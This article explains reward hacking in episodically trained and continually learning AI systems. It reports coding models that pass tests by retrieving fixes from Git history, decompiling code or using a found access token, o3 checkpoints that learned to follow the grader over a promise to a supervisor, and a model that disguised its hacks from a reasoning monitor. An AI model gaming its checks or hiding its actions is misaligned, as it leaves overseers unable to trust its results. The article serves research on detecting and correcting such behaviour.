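# Reward hacking in systems that keep learning after deployment, compared with episodic training

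## Background: rewards, episodes and systems that learn after release

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The term is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for each. Researchers have mostly studied reward hacking in systems that train on tasks with a beginning and an end, and that stop learning before release. Many commercial systems keep learning after release, including those used by music services, online shops, ride-hailing platforms and coding assistants. They retrain on their users' behaviour, some of them every few minutes, and that behaviour depends in part on what the system last showed the users.

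### Policies, rewards and proxies

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A chess program's policy, for example, maps board positions to moves. After an action, the system receives a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward actions more likely. In the simple setting of *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026), a recommender offers one item to one user, and the reward is 1 if the user clicks and 0 if the user skips.

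Designers can seldom measure what they want directly. An online shop, for example, cannot log whether a customer found what she needed, so it counts clicks. The proxy reward is the quantity that the system measures and optimises, and the intended objective is what the designers wanted that quantity to represent. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended objective, or that damage it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it similarly, as maximising the proxy while degrading or bypassing the objective.

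*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which gave the first formal definition of the term, includes an example from outside computing, in which universities reject their most qualified applicants to look selective and raise their ratings. The rating is supposed to reflect the quality of the university, but rejecting these applicants raises it whether or not it makes the university better.

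The definition does not require intent. Reward hacking can arise simply because the algorithm makes an action more frequent after it happens to raise the reward. The definition also depends on what the designers wanted. If a company wants only clicks, a system rewarded for clicks is not hacking its reward by getting more of them, even if customers dislike the result.

### Episodes, resets and frozen models

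An episode is one attempt at a task with a definite end, such as a game of Go or a programming exercise. Episodic training consists of many such attempts, with the environment reset to a starting state after each one. Resets let the learner try different actions from the same position, and they let researchers estimate how good a policy is by running it repeatedly and averaging the results. They also remove the side effects of the policy's actions on its environment before the next episode begins.

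Reinforcement learning systems usually stop learning when training ends. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) traces this practice to the field's traditional view of its problem, in which an optimal policy exists and nothing remains to learn once the algorithm has found it. Work is therefore divided into a training phase that produces a finished artefact and a testing phase that scores it. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, calls this approach "train-then-fix". Its examples include the backgammon program TD-Gammon, AlphaGo, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. Engineers trained each of these policies at length and then held it fixed.

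For most language models, a company trains a checkpoint (one saved version of the model's parameters), tests it, releases it, and starts work on the next. This process is useful for addressing reward hacking because testers inspect the same version that people will use.

### Learners that never settle

Outside the laboratory, the environment does not reset between a system's decisions. If a platform sends a driver across town, its next decision has to start with the driver there. If a user watches a recommended video, the next recommendation goes to someone who has already seen it. Elelimy and colleagues write that in such a setting, "All the past experience is training, and all future experience is testing."

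Behdin and her co-authors take their definition of the continual case from *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023), where a problem is continual if "the best agents never stop learning". The formal definition starts from a basis, which is a set of fixed policies, such as those given by every possible setting of a particular neural network's weights. A learning rule uses the whole history of actions and observations to select one member of the basis to act next. An agent settles if, after some possible history, it behaves like one fixed member of the basis forever. An agent that never settles, whatever happens, is a continual learning agent relative to that basis. The problem is continual if every optimal agent is of this kind.

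In a small experiment, Abel and colleagues built an environment out of ten hidden worlds with different rules and rewards. At each step, the active world had a 0.001 probability of changing without notice. They ran two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps running estimates of how much reward each action leads to. One version corrected its estimates by a constant fraction for as long as it ran, while the other shrank its corrections towards zero and so converged. Averaged over 250 runs, the version that kept correcting earned more reward, a result the researchers call unsurprising.

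This definition describes a problem, and a company facing it may still freeze a policy where updating would help, or keep updating on other problems where a fixed policy would do. Behdin and colleagues apply the definition to products, arguing that a deployed system faces a continual problem whenever the world is too complex for it to reach an optimal policy and a reward signal keeps arriving. They exempt checkers, which a program has already solved. A product is a continual learner if it keeps updating after deployment from the data its own use produces.

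Their argument applies only where the reward signal can be trusted. They name click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as reliable feedback that companies leave unused. These figures are reliable as measurements, but the risk of reward hacking depends on whether they are also reliable proxies for the intended objective.

### What deployed learners observe and optimise

Systems that keep learning after deployment fall roughly into three groups: contextual bandits, recommenders, and assistants that companies fine-tune on user feedback. These groups overlap, since a contextual bandit can serve as a recommender.

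A contextual bandit picks from a menu of options, given some information about the situation, and sees the reward only for what it picked. The American retailer Target uses one to arrange its product pages. As Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for the Next Click*, describe it, the system chooses and orders seven recommendation panels out of eighteen. It observes the item's category and price, whether the item is on sale, and whether the visitor has recently looked at it. A click on a panel earns 1 and no click earns 0. For each panel the algorithm computes

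score = xᵀθ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x),

where x is the list of observed features, θ the panel's learned weights, and A a running record of the situations in which the system has already shown that panel. The first term is the predicted reward. The second is a bonus for panels with little data in similar situations, which makes the system explore, and α sets its size. In a live test on the web, click-through rose 4.9% over a fixed layout and order conversion 2.8%. Rath and colleagues are open about the click being a proxy, and plan to put orders and basket additions into the reward directly.

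A recommender ranks a catalogue that may hold millions of items, usually with a neural network that processes the user's history. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026), by the Sona team at Yandex Music, describes a system that observes plays, skips, likes and dislikes, and learns both to predict the next track in a listener's history and to copy the rankings of a larger model trained on engagement. The team tested it on smart speakers, where playback starts without the listener naming an artist or a mood, so the system has wide latitude in choosing tracks. New weights go into service every ten minutes. The team also notes that familiar tracks reliably keep people listening, while the benefits of discovering new favourites appear only over a longer period. A reward based on this week's listening time would therefore capture the value of familiar tracks much better than that of discoveries.

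Other large recommenders update at a comparable pace. ByteDance's *Monolith* (2022) keeps training after deployment and sends new parameters to the serving machines every few minutes. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes the advertising system of the video platform Kuaishou, which serves over 400 million users and pushes updates in real time.

Assistants read conversations or codebases and write text, and their reward has to come from how people react. Meta's method in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) labels each response by whether the user gave it a "love" reaction, trains a second model to predict that reaction, and then trains the assistant to score well on the prediction as well as on helpfulness and safety. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp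 and Messenger, eight of them after the public launch. The team trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used the predictions to select training examples. Because user signals were noisy, the main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators.

The stated goal of that project is engagement, so longer conversations count as success by its designers' standard. The same paper also lists users' well-being among the product's purposes, and someone who took that as the objective could suspect that the rise in engagement was reward hacking.

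### Two loops in detail: Cursor Tab and Lyft

Cursor is a code editor, and Cursor Tab is its feature for predicting a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model runs at every keystroke or cursor movement, more than 400 million times a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

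0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p exceeds one quarter. A policy that maximises this reward stays silent whenever it is less sure than that. The real reward also takes account of the size of a suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method. The model's choices vary randomly, the system records which ones earn reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make those more likely. The mathematics holds only for on-policy data, which is data produced by the version of the model about to be updated. Each update therefore makes the existing data out of date, and the company has to release the new checkpoint to users to collect more. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which 25 to 33 million requests arrive. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate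 was 28% higher. Acceptance is a proxy for the intended objective, which is to make programmers more productive. Under the simplified reward, a suggestion that a programmer accepts and deletes a minute later earns as much as one the programmer keeps.

Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders runs much faster. Every few seconds it gathers the waiting riders and available drivers and chooses the set of pairings with the highest total value. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, define that value through V(s), the amount a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another $150, the value of that starting point is $225. After each match the system corrects its estimate:

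V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s)].

Here r is the fare, d is the length of the trip, s′ is where and when it ends, γ is a discount on later earnings, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the trip's actual value, including expected earnings from its destination onward, and the value the system had expected. When a driver is idle, r is zero and the estimate for that spot falls. The system then uses the corrected values to choose pairings in the next cycle.

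Earlier ride-hailing systems learned such values offline and left them unchanged for up to a week. Lyft introduced the new method everywhere in late 2021, after a month of switching it on and off across its markets. The company estimates that the method adds more than $30 million in revenue a year.

### From monthly releases to updates every few seconds

| System | Feedback it learns from | Time between updates | Source |
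|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat characters | annotators' preferences, thumbs-up, continued chats | about a month | Nie and colleagues |
| Target's page layout | clicks | a day | Rath and colleagues |
| Cursor Tab | accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | Jackson and colleagues |
| Yandex Music | plays, skips, likes | 10 minutes | *Sona Technical Report* |
| Lyft's matching | fares and matching outcomes | a few seconds | Azagirre and colleagues |

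No sharp line separates systems that learn after release from those that don't, because even the ones that learn are frozen between updates. Even Cursor Tab's model stays fixed for two hours at a time. Cursor's larger assistant, Composer, which has hacked its reward in several documented ways, gets a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). Target's algorithm, as its designers describe it, learns from every interaction, but the deployed model retrains once a day.

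That gap between algorithm and product is common. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026) notes that the bottleneck in deployed bandits is often the update itself, which involves data pipelines, privacy checks and human validation. Under suitable assumptions, a bandit can come close to the best possible performance over T interactions with on the order of log log T updates, a number that barely grows as T increases. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate learning rule but object that people outside the system usually decide when it happens.

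Episodic training and continual learning differ in degree. A model that its maker retrains once a year on logs of its own use is a slow continual learner. Shorter intervals between updates leave less time to examine each version before the next replaces it. Meta could give each new chat model a seven-day trial against the old one. Yandex's main trial also lasted seven days, but its model updated every ten minutes, so the trial covered about a thousand sets of weights and evaluated the learning procedure rather than any single model.

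### Four sources of change after release

Behdin and colleagues give four reasons why the conditions a deployed system faces come to differ from those in training. First, the environment changes by itself, with the seasons, the market or the ageing of hardware. Second, the goals change, as when regulators or managers revise what counts as good behaviour. Third, the system encounters new situations, because no finite training phase covers everything. They consider this the main pressure on Cursor Tab, which keeps encountering unfamiliar code. Fourth, the system's own actions change what it encounters next, as when a recommender suggests certain content so often that the user's preferences shift.

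Changes caused by the system's own actions matter most for reward hacking. A learner can only adapt to outside changes such as a new season or a new regulation. When its own actions alter the people or the data, it can also raise its score by making its future inputs easier to score well on. A frozen recommender may change its users too, but its parameters do not respond to the change, whereas a continual learner trains on the changed behaviour.

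Behdin and her co-authors rate this source as primary at Lyft and only implicit at Cursor Tab. The second rating seems low, since every suggestion a programmer accepts becomes part of the code the model uses for its next prediction. The Lyft case shows that such influence need not be a fault. Each match moves a car, which helps determine which matches are possible later, and the designers built the value function to account for this. Moving cars to where riders will want them is the service Lyft sells. A music or video recommender can change its users' tastes, which affect the clicks and plays that make up its reward.

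## How reward hacking arises and is corrected in episodic training

When training consists of separate episodes, a learner has little chance to influence the people or data that determine its reward, but it can still exploit any difference between the proxy reward and the intended objective. Most of the theory of reward hacking concerns this simpler case, and developers have a fairly settled routine for correcting the hacking.

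### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues define hackability for a pair of reward functions, one of which is the proxy and the other the "true" reward, meaning the intended objective expressed as a number. Let P(π) be the total proxy reward that a policy π can expect, and T(π) its total true reward. The pair is hackable if two of the available policies, π and π′, satisfy

P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π).

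Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers the two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Even though this proxy ignores the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher on it than another while being worse for the owner.

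The second proxy becomes hackable too once the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, for an expected proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which choose their actions with some probability, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy the same way. The proof relies on expected reward being a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If neither reward is constant and the two rank policies differently, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

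By this definition almost every proxy is hackable, including many that cause no trouble in practice, because it requires only that a harmful change exists, even if training never finds it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises the definition as too restrictive and sets a threshold instead. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before optimisation, is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The correlation requirement excludes proxies such as the true reward with its sign reversed, where a bad result is unsurprising and few people would call it hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this version in its proofs.

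### The overoptimisation curve

Neither definition predicts how far a developer can optimise against a proxy before the true reward starts to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this for language models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the larger reward model scored its answers.

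One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured the distance from the starting model by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed the formula

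true reward = d(a − b·d),

where a sets the initial gain and b the rate at which overoptimisation cancels it. Take a = 1 and b = 0.1 as an illustration. The true reward is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, falls back to 1.6 at d = 8 and reaches zero at d = 10. The proxy keeps rising the whole way. A developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress between d = 5 and d = 10, while the model lost everything it had gained.

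These values of a and b are invented, and reaching d = 5 by best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. The largest test by Gao and colleagues used 60,000 answers, which corresponds to a d of about 3.2. They had chosen the formula after seeing data only up to 1,000 answers, and it successfully predicted the results of the larger test.

For reinforcement learning, the formula that best fit the true reward was d(a − b·log d). Larger proxy models and more training data let optimisation reach a higher true reward. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, had about the same effect as stopping early.

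Random error in the proxy does not by itself explain why the true reward falls. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of proxy reward would bring on average

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

points of true reward. With equal variances that is half a point, so optimisation would be less useful than it looked but never harmful. Gao and colleagues infer that either the noise has a different form or some other mechanism is at work. One candidate is that optimisation pushes the model towards answers unlike any that the proxy saw in training.

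*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons and K is how far, in KL divergence, optimisation may move the policy from its starting point. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no benefit. Performance improves slowly with more data. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million doubles log M but improves performance by only about 40%.

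### How a shortcut spreads during training

Coding models often train against a test suite instead of a reward model. The model edits a program, the tests run, and passing them earns the reward. A common algorithm for this, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. Each attempt gets an advantage,

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation,

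and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

This favours hacks on difficult tasks. Suppose 16 attempts at a hard task include 15 honest failures and one hack that passes. With a reward of 1 for passing, the hack's advantage is about 3.9. On an easier task where half the attempts pass honestly, each success has an advantage of only 1, so the rare hack is reinforced nearly four times as strongly.

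Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, observed this in a controlled setting at Tencent. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 256 code repositories whose tests had known weaknesses. Each run lasted 160 steps, with 256 attempts per step. Without countermeasures, hacking stayed rare for about 50 steps and rose sharply at step 72. In the last ten steps, 66% of attempts were hacks. On separate tasks with the same kind of weakness, the hack rate rose from 0% before the run to 83% after it. The share of those tasks the model could really solve within eight attempts went from 24.2% to 21.7%, a difference that could be chance.

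Before the run, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 8,000 honest transcripts and 3,000 containing hacks, which made hacking easier to learn than it might otherwise have been. The result is therefore good evidence of how quickly reinforcement can spread a shortcut the model has already seen, but weaker evidence of how often a model discovers one on its own.

### Hacks in simulated coding tasks

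Developers of larger models report many hacks that their models found during training. *One to More, More to One* (2026) separates these into verifier exploitation, where the agent changes or bypasses the tests, and solution leakage, where it finds the answer instead of working it out. Leakage is common in repository-repair tasks, where the model gets a real software project as it stood before someone fixed a bug and has to write the fix. If the project's Git history (its record of changes) still includes later versions, the model can look up the fix.

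During the training of *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), agents did this and also downloaded the original source code from GitHub or through Python's package installer. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model copied a missing function from a folder of build files. On another task, it copied the code from a parallel source directory and fixed the resulting import errors. These submissions could pass the tests because the code was correct, but they did not meet the objective of training a model to write such code itself.

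Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes more elaborate cases. In some of Composer's training tasks, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to rebuild it, with the original tests as the reward. On one task, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out its file format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. On another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor attributes the increasingly sophisticated workarounds to the model's growing ability, which implies that a list of loopholes drawn up before training will miss some that matter later. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes leaks built into an environment from shortcuts that depend on what the policy has learned to do. Even after developers cleaned up the known leaks, successes could still depend on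 shortcuts.

Blocking a hack throughout training can also keep a model from learning to do it well. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the environment intercepted attempts to retrieve fixes through Git and returned a warning. When the researchers later let the trained model use Git freely, its success rate fell from 61.4% to 58.4%. *SWE-Master* suggests that the model was bad at this kind of hack because it had never practised it. This explanation is tentative because the drop is small and only 28 attempts involved such hacking.

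### Models that follow the grader

Besides particular tricks, a model can learn the more general strategy of doing whatever it expects the grader to reward. This strategy is hard to detect because the model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test whether a model follows its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a task that required breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the model follows its grader, the two copies should behave differently.

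The researchers applied this test to checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during reinforcement learning. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack its rewards, which was more than twice as sensitive as the original to what the grader supposedly rewarded.

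It is unclear how far the o3 result generalizes. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. That was a course project on a different model, so it hardly refutes the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produces models that follow the grader.

Counting hacks also doesn't measure how much a model follows the grader. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the same stretch of o3's training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, while the successful hacking they could observe remained very low across the training environments.

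Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread in training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis. It is plausible because, if 10,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can gain from 100 updates, while a habit of working out what the grader checks can gain from all 10,000. Varied training is a standard remedy for narrow tricks, but it may encourage reward seeking, which is a more general problem.

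Reward hacking may also affect a model's behaviour on other tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited by Højmark and colleagues, found that training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same tests on o3's checkpoints and found no such behaviour, though their model had rarely hacked successfully.

### The usual correction

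Developers usually correct reward hacking by inspecting the transcripts, patching the grader or the environment, restarting training from a clean checkpoint, and testing the result before release.

Correction starts with inspecting what the model did, because a hack that passes the tests can't be detected from the score. The monitor in *The Verification Horizon* checks the commands a model ran, the files it opened, its network connections and its final edit. *One to More, More to One* scans complete transcripts for searches of the original repository, downloads of patches and any access to the commit containing the fix.

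Patching the environment then removes the opportunity to hack. For Git leaks, the same team resets each repository to the version before the fix and deletes later tags, other branches, links to outside copies and any leftover objects from which Git could restore the future code. They keep older tags because some projects need them to build. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) goes further by sending a "hack agent" into each cleaned environment to look for remaining leaks, fixing any it finds, and running the agent again.

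In the experiment described above, Lu and colleagues compared patching with other responses. Their repair system accepts a patch only if the task description stays intact, the hack fails when replayed, and known good solutions still pass.

| Response to suspected hacking | Hacks during training | New tasks really solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalise attempts when a monitor sees hacking in the model's reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
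| Penalise attempts when an execution check finds hacking | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Remove the task from training | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Leave the flagged attempt out of the update | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the environment | 0.06% | 46.7% |

The penalty based on the model's reasoning failed because the model learned to disguise its hacks, and after step 67 the monitor caught fewer than 1% of them. Repair had the best results, but checking how the code ran and then either penalising or ignoring flagged attempts reduced hacking nearly as much. Repair's main advantage was that the model learned more about programming, and its lead over ignoring flagged attempts was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

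A patch does not change the model's parameters, which may still favour the old shortcut. Under GRPO, further training discourages a patched hack only when another attempt in the group succeeds. If all 16 attempts fail, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the hack spread avoids having to train the habit away. In the unprotected Tencent run, a checkpoint from step 50 would have predated most of the hacking. But it can be hard to tell whether a checkpoint is clean. The model at step 0 showed no hacking on the separate tasks, even though it had already trained on 3,000 transcripts of hacks.

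Tests before release need the same protection as training, because benchmarks contain similar leaks. Cursor audited transcripts from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of its successes, Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. With the Git history sealed and internet access restricted, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. *K2-Horizon* (2026) found less hacking in its audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1. A second model reviewed 500 passing attempts and judged 24 of them to be hacks, which lowered the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. In one of these, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, then found a GitHub access token and downloaded the benchmark's solution.

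ImpossibleBench measures hacking directly. It changes the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by hacking or by writing special cases. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers used it on versions of gpt-oss-20b that they had first trained to have a particular character. These versions still hacked after reinforcement learning in hackable environments, so instilling good values beforehand did not remove the need to fix the environment.

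### Four conditions, and where real runs breach them

This routine relies on four conditions: the environment resets between attempts, the grader stays fixed during a run, the task distribution does not depend on the model, and developers inspect the model before users interact with it. Real episodic runs already sometimes violate each of these conditions.

Resets let developers replay a hack and check whether a patch stops it. They also limit what a learner can gain by altering its surroundings. But a reset can be incomplete. In Composer's case, the feature was removed from the code, but a leftover cache kept traces of it on the disk. The protocol in *One to More, More to One* discards any episode in which the clean-up failed.

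A fixed grader makes scores from different points in a run comparable. If the grader changes, a fall in reward may mean that the model got worse or that a loophole closed. Lu and colleagues deliberately patch the grader during training, and the monitor in *The Verification Horizon* corrects suspicious rewards during the run. The Tencent system also lets the model influence its grader, because each hack the model finds can trigger a change. Developers can still determine why the reward fell by saving old attempts and rescoring them with the new tests.

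The tasks often depend on the model as well. As Composer came to solve most of its training problems, Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run. The Tencent run that removed every task on which the detector flagged a hack had dropped 251 of its 256 tasks by step 55, so the model's earlier behaviour had determined which five remained. This is a small-scale version of the feedback loop in deployed systems, although here the developers control the rule that selects the tasks and can restore the original set at any time.

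Inspection before release is never complete, and developers learn about some failures from users. According to OpenAI, developers use misbehaviour caught in deployment to build new evaluations, then try to improve their models' results on them. If the deployed model is frozen, investigators can examine the version that misbehaved for as long as they need. Cursor also trains Composer on live use, and has had to deal with further hacks there while frequently replacing the model.

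## How a deployed model changes the data it is next trained on

Unlike the tasks in a training run, the people who supply a deployed system's data respond to what the system does. Researchers study this as performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it predicts. If a map service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and the road fills up, which makes the forecast less accurate. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it, which helps make the prediction come true.

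Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem of predictions changing what they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. A graph of the outcome against the forecast then runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge without a break, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

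### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the question to machine learning in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce once that model is in use, and they call D the distribution map. For a bank that predicts loan defaults, D(θ) covers the applicants' finances and whether they repay. The model can affect both, because applicants change how they use credit cards to get a better score, and a high predicted risk brings a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

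Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on data from a distribution D. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ. The theory uses losses, but negating a reward gives a loss, so performative risk can represent a deployed system's proxy reward.

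The basic framework leaves out all outside causes of change, such as seasons and competitors. This isolates auto-induced distributional shift, the change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. The map from models to data also has no memory, so releasing the same model twice produces the same data.

### Stable models and optimal models

The usual response to changing data is to retrain. In the simplest version, a company releases the model θₜ, collects data from the resulting distribution D(θₜ), and picks as θₜ₊₁ the model with the lowest loss on those data. A model is performatively stable if this procedure leaves it unchanged. A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data its own release would produce. The two can differ because retraining compares all candidate models on data produced by the current one.

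Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θX, and the true probability is

0.5 + μX + εθX.

μ is the real connection between the feature and the coin, and ε is the prediction's influence on the coin. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the result, where heads is 1 and tails is 0. In this example, μ and ε are both 0.2.

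A developer who studied the coin before releasing any model would choose θ = 0.2 and predict heads 70% of the time when X = 1. Once the model is in use, the true rate rises to 74%. Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496, approaching the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

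| Model | θ | Predicted rate of heads when X = 1 | True rate when X = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has the lowest loss but the least accurate probabilities. If p is the true rate and q is the predicted rate, the expected squared loss is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term measures how unpredictable the coin is, and the second measures how wrong the forecast is. The terms are 0.1875 and 0 for the stable model, and 0.1789 and 0.0044 for the optimal model. The optimal model's exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. This reduces the first term by 0.0086, which is more than the 0.0044 that the exaggeration adds to the second.

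### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions. First, the loss is γ-strongly convex in the parameters, so on any given data it has a single lowest point, and its slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from that point. Second, the loss is β-smooth, so moving a data point by one unit changes the slope by at most β. Third, the distribution map is ε-sensitive, so changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

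If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model θ*, and after t rounds of retraining

‖θₜ − θ*‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖.

With εβ/γ = 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to about a thousandth of its starting value. In the coin example, each round cuts the remaining distance to a fifth.

The proof compares two models, θ and φ, and the models G(θ) and G(φ) that retraining would produce from them.

1. By sensitivity, the data from θ and the data from φ are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart.
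2. By smoothness, the slope of the average loss at any fixed point therefore differs between the two data sets by at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
3. On the data from φ, the slope at G(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is the minimum there. On the data from θ, the slope at that same point is then at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
4. By strong convexity, a point with such a small slope lies within (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖ of the minimum, which is G(θ).

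Steps 3 and 4 assume that the minimum is not at the edge of the allowed range, but the full proof also covers that case. Each round of retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. When this factor is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting model.

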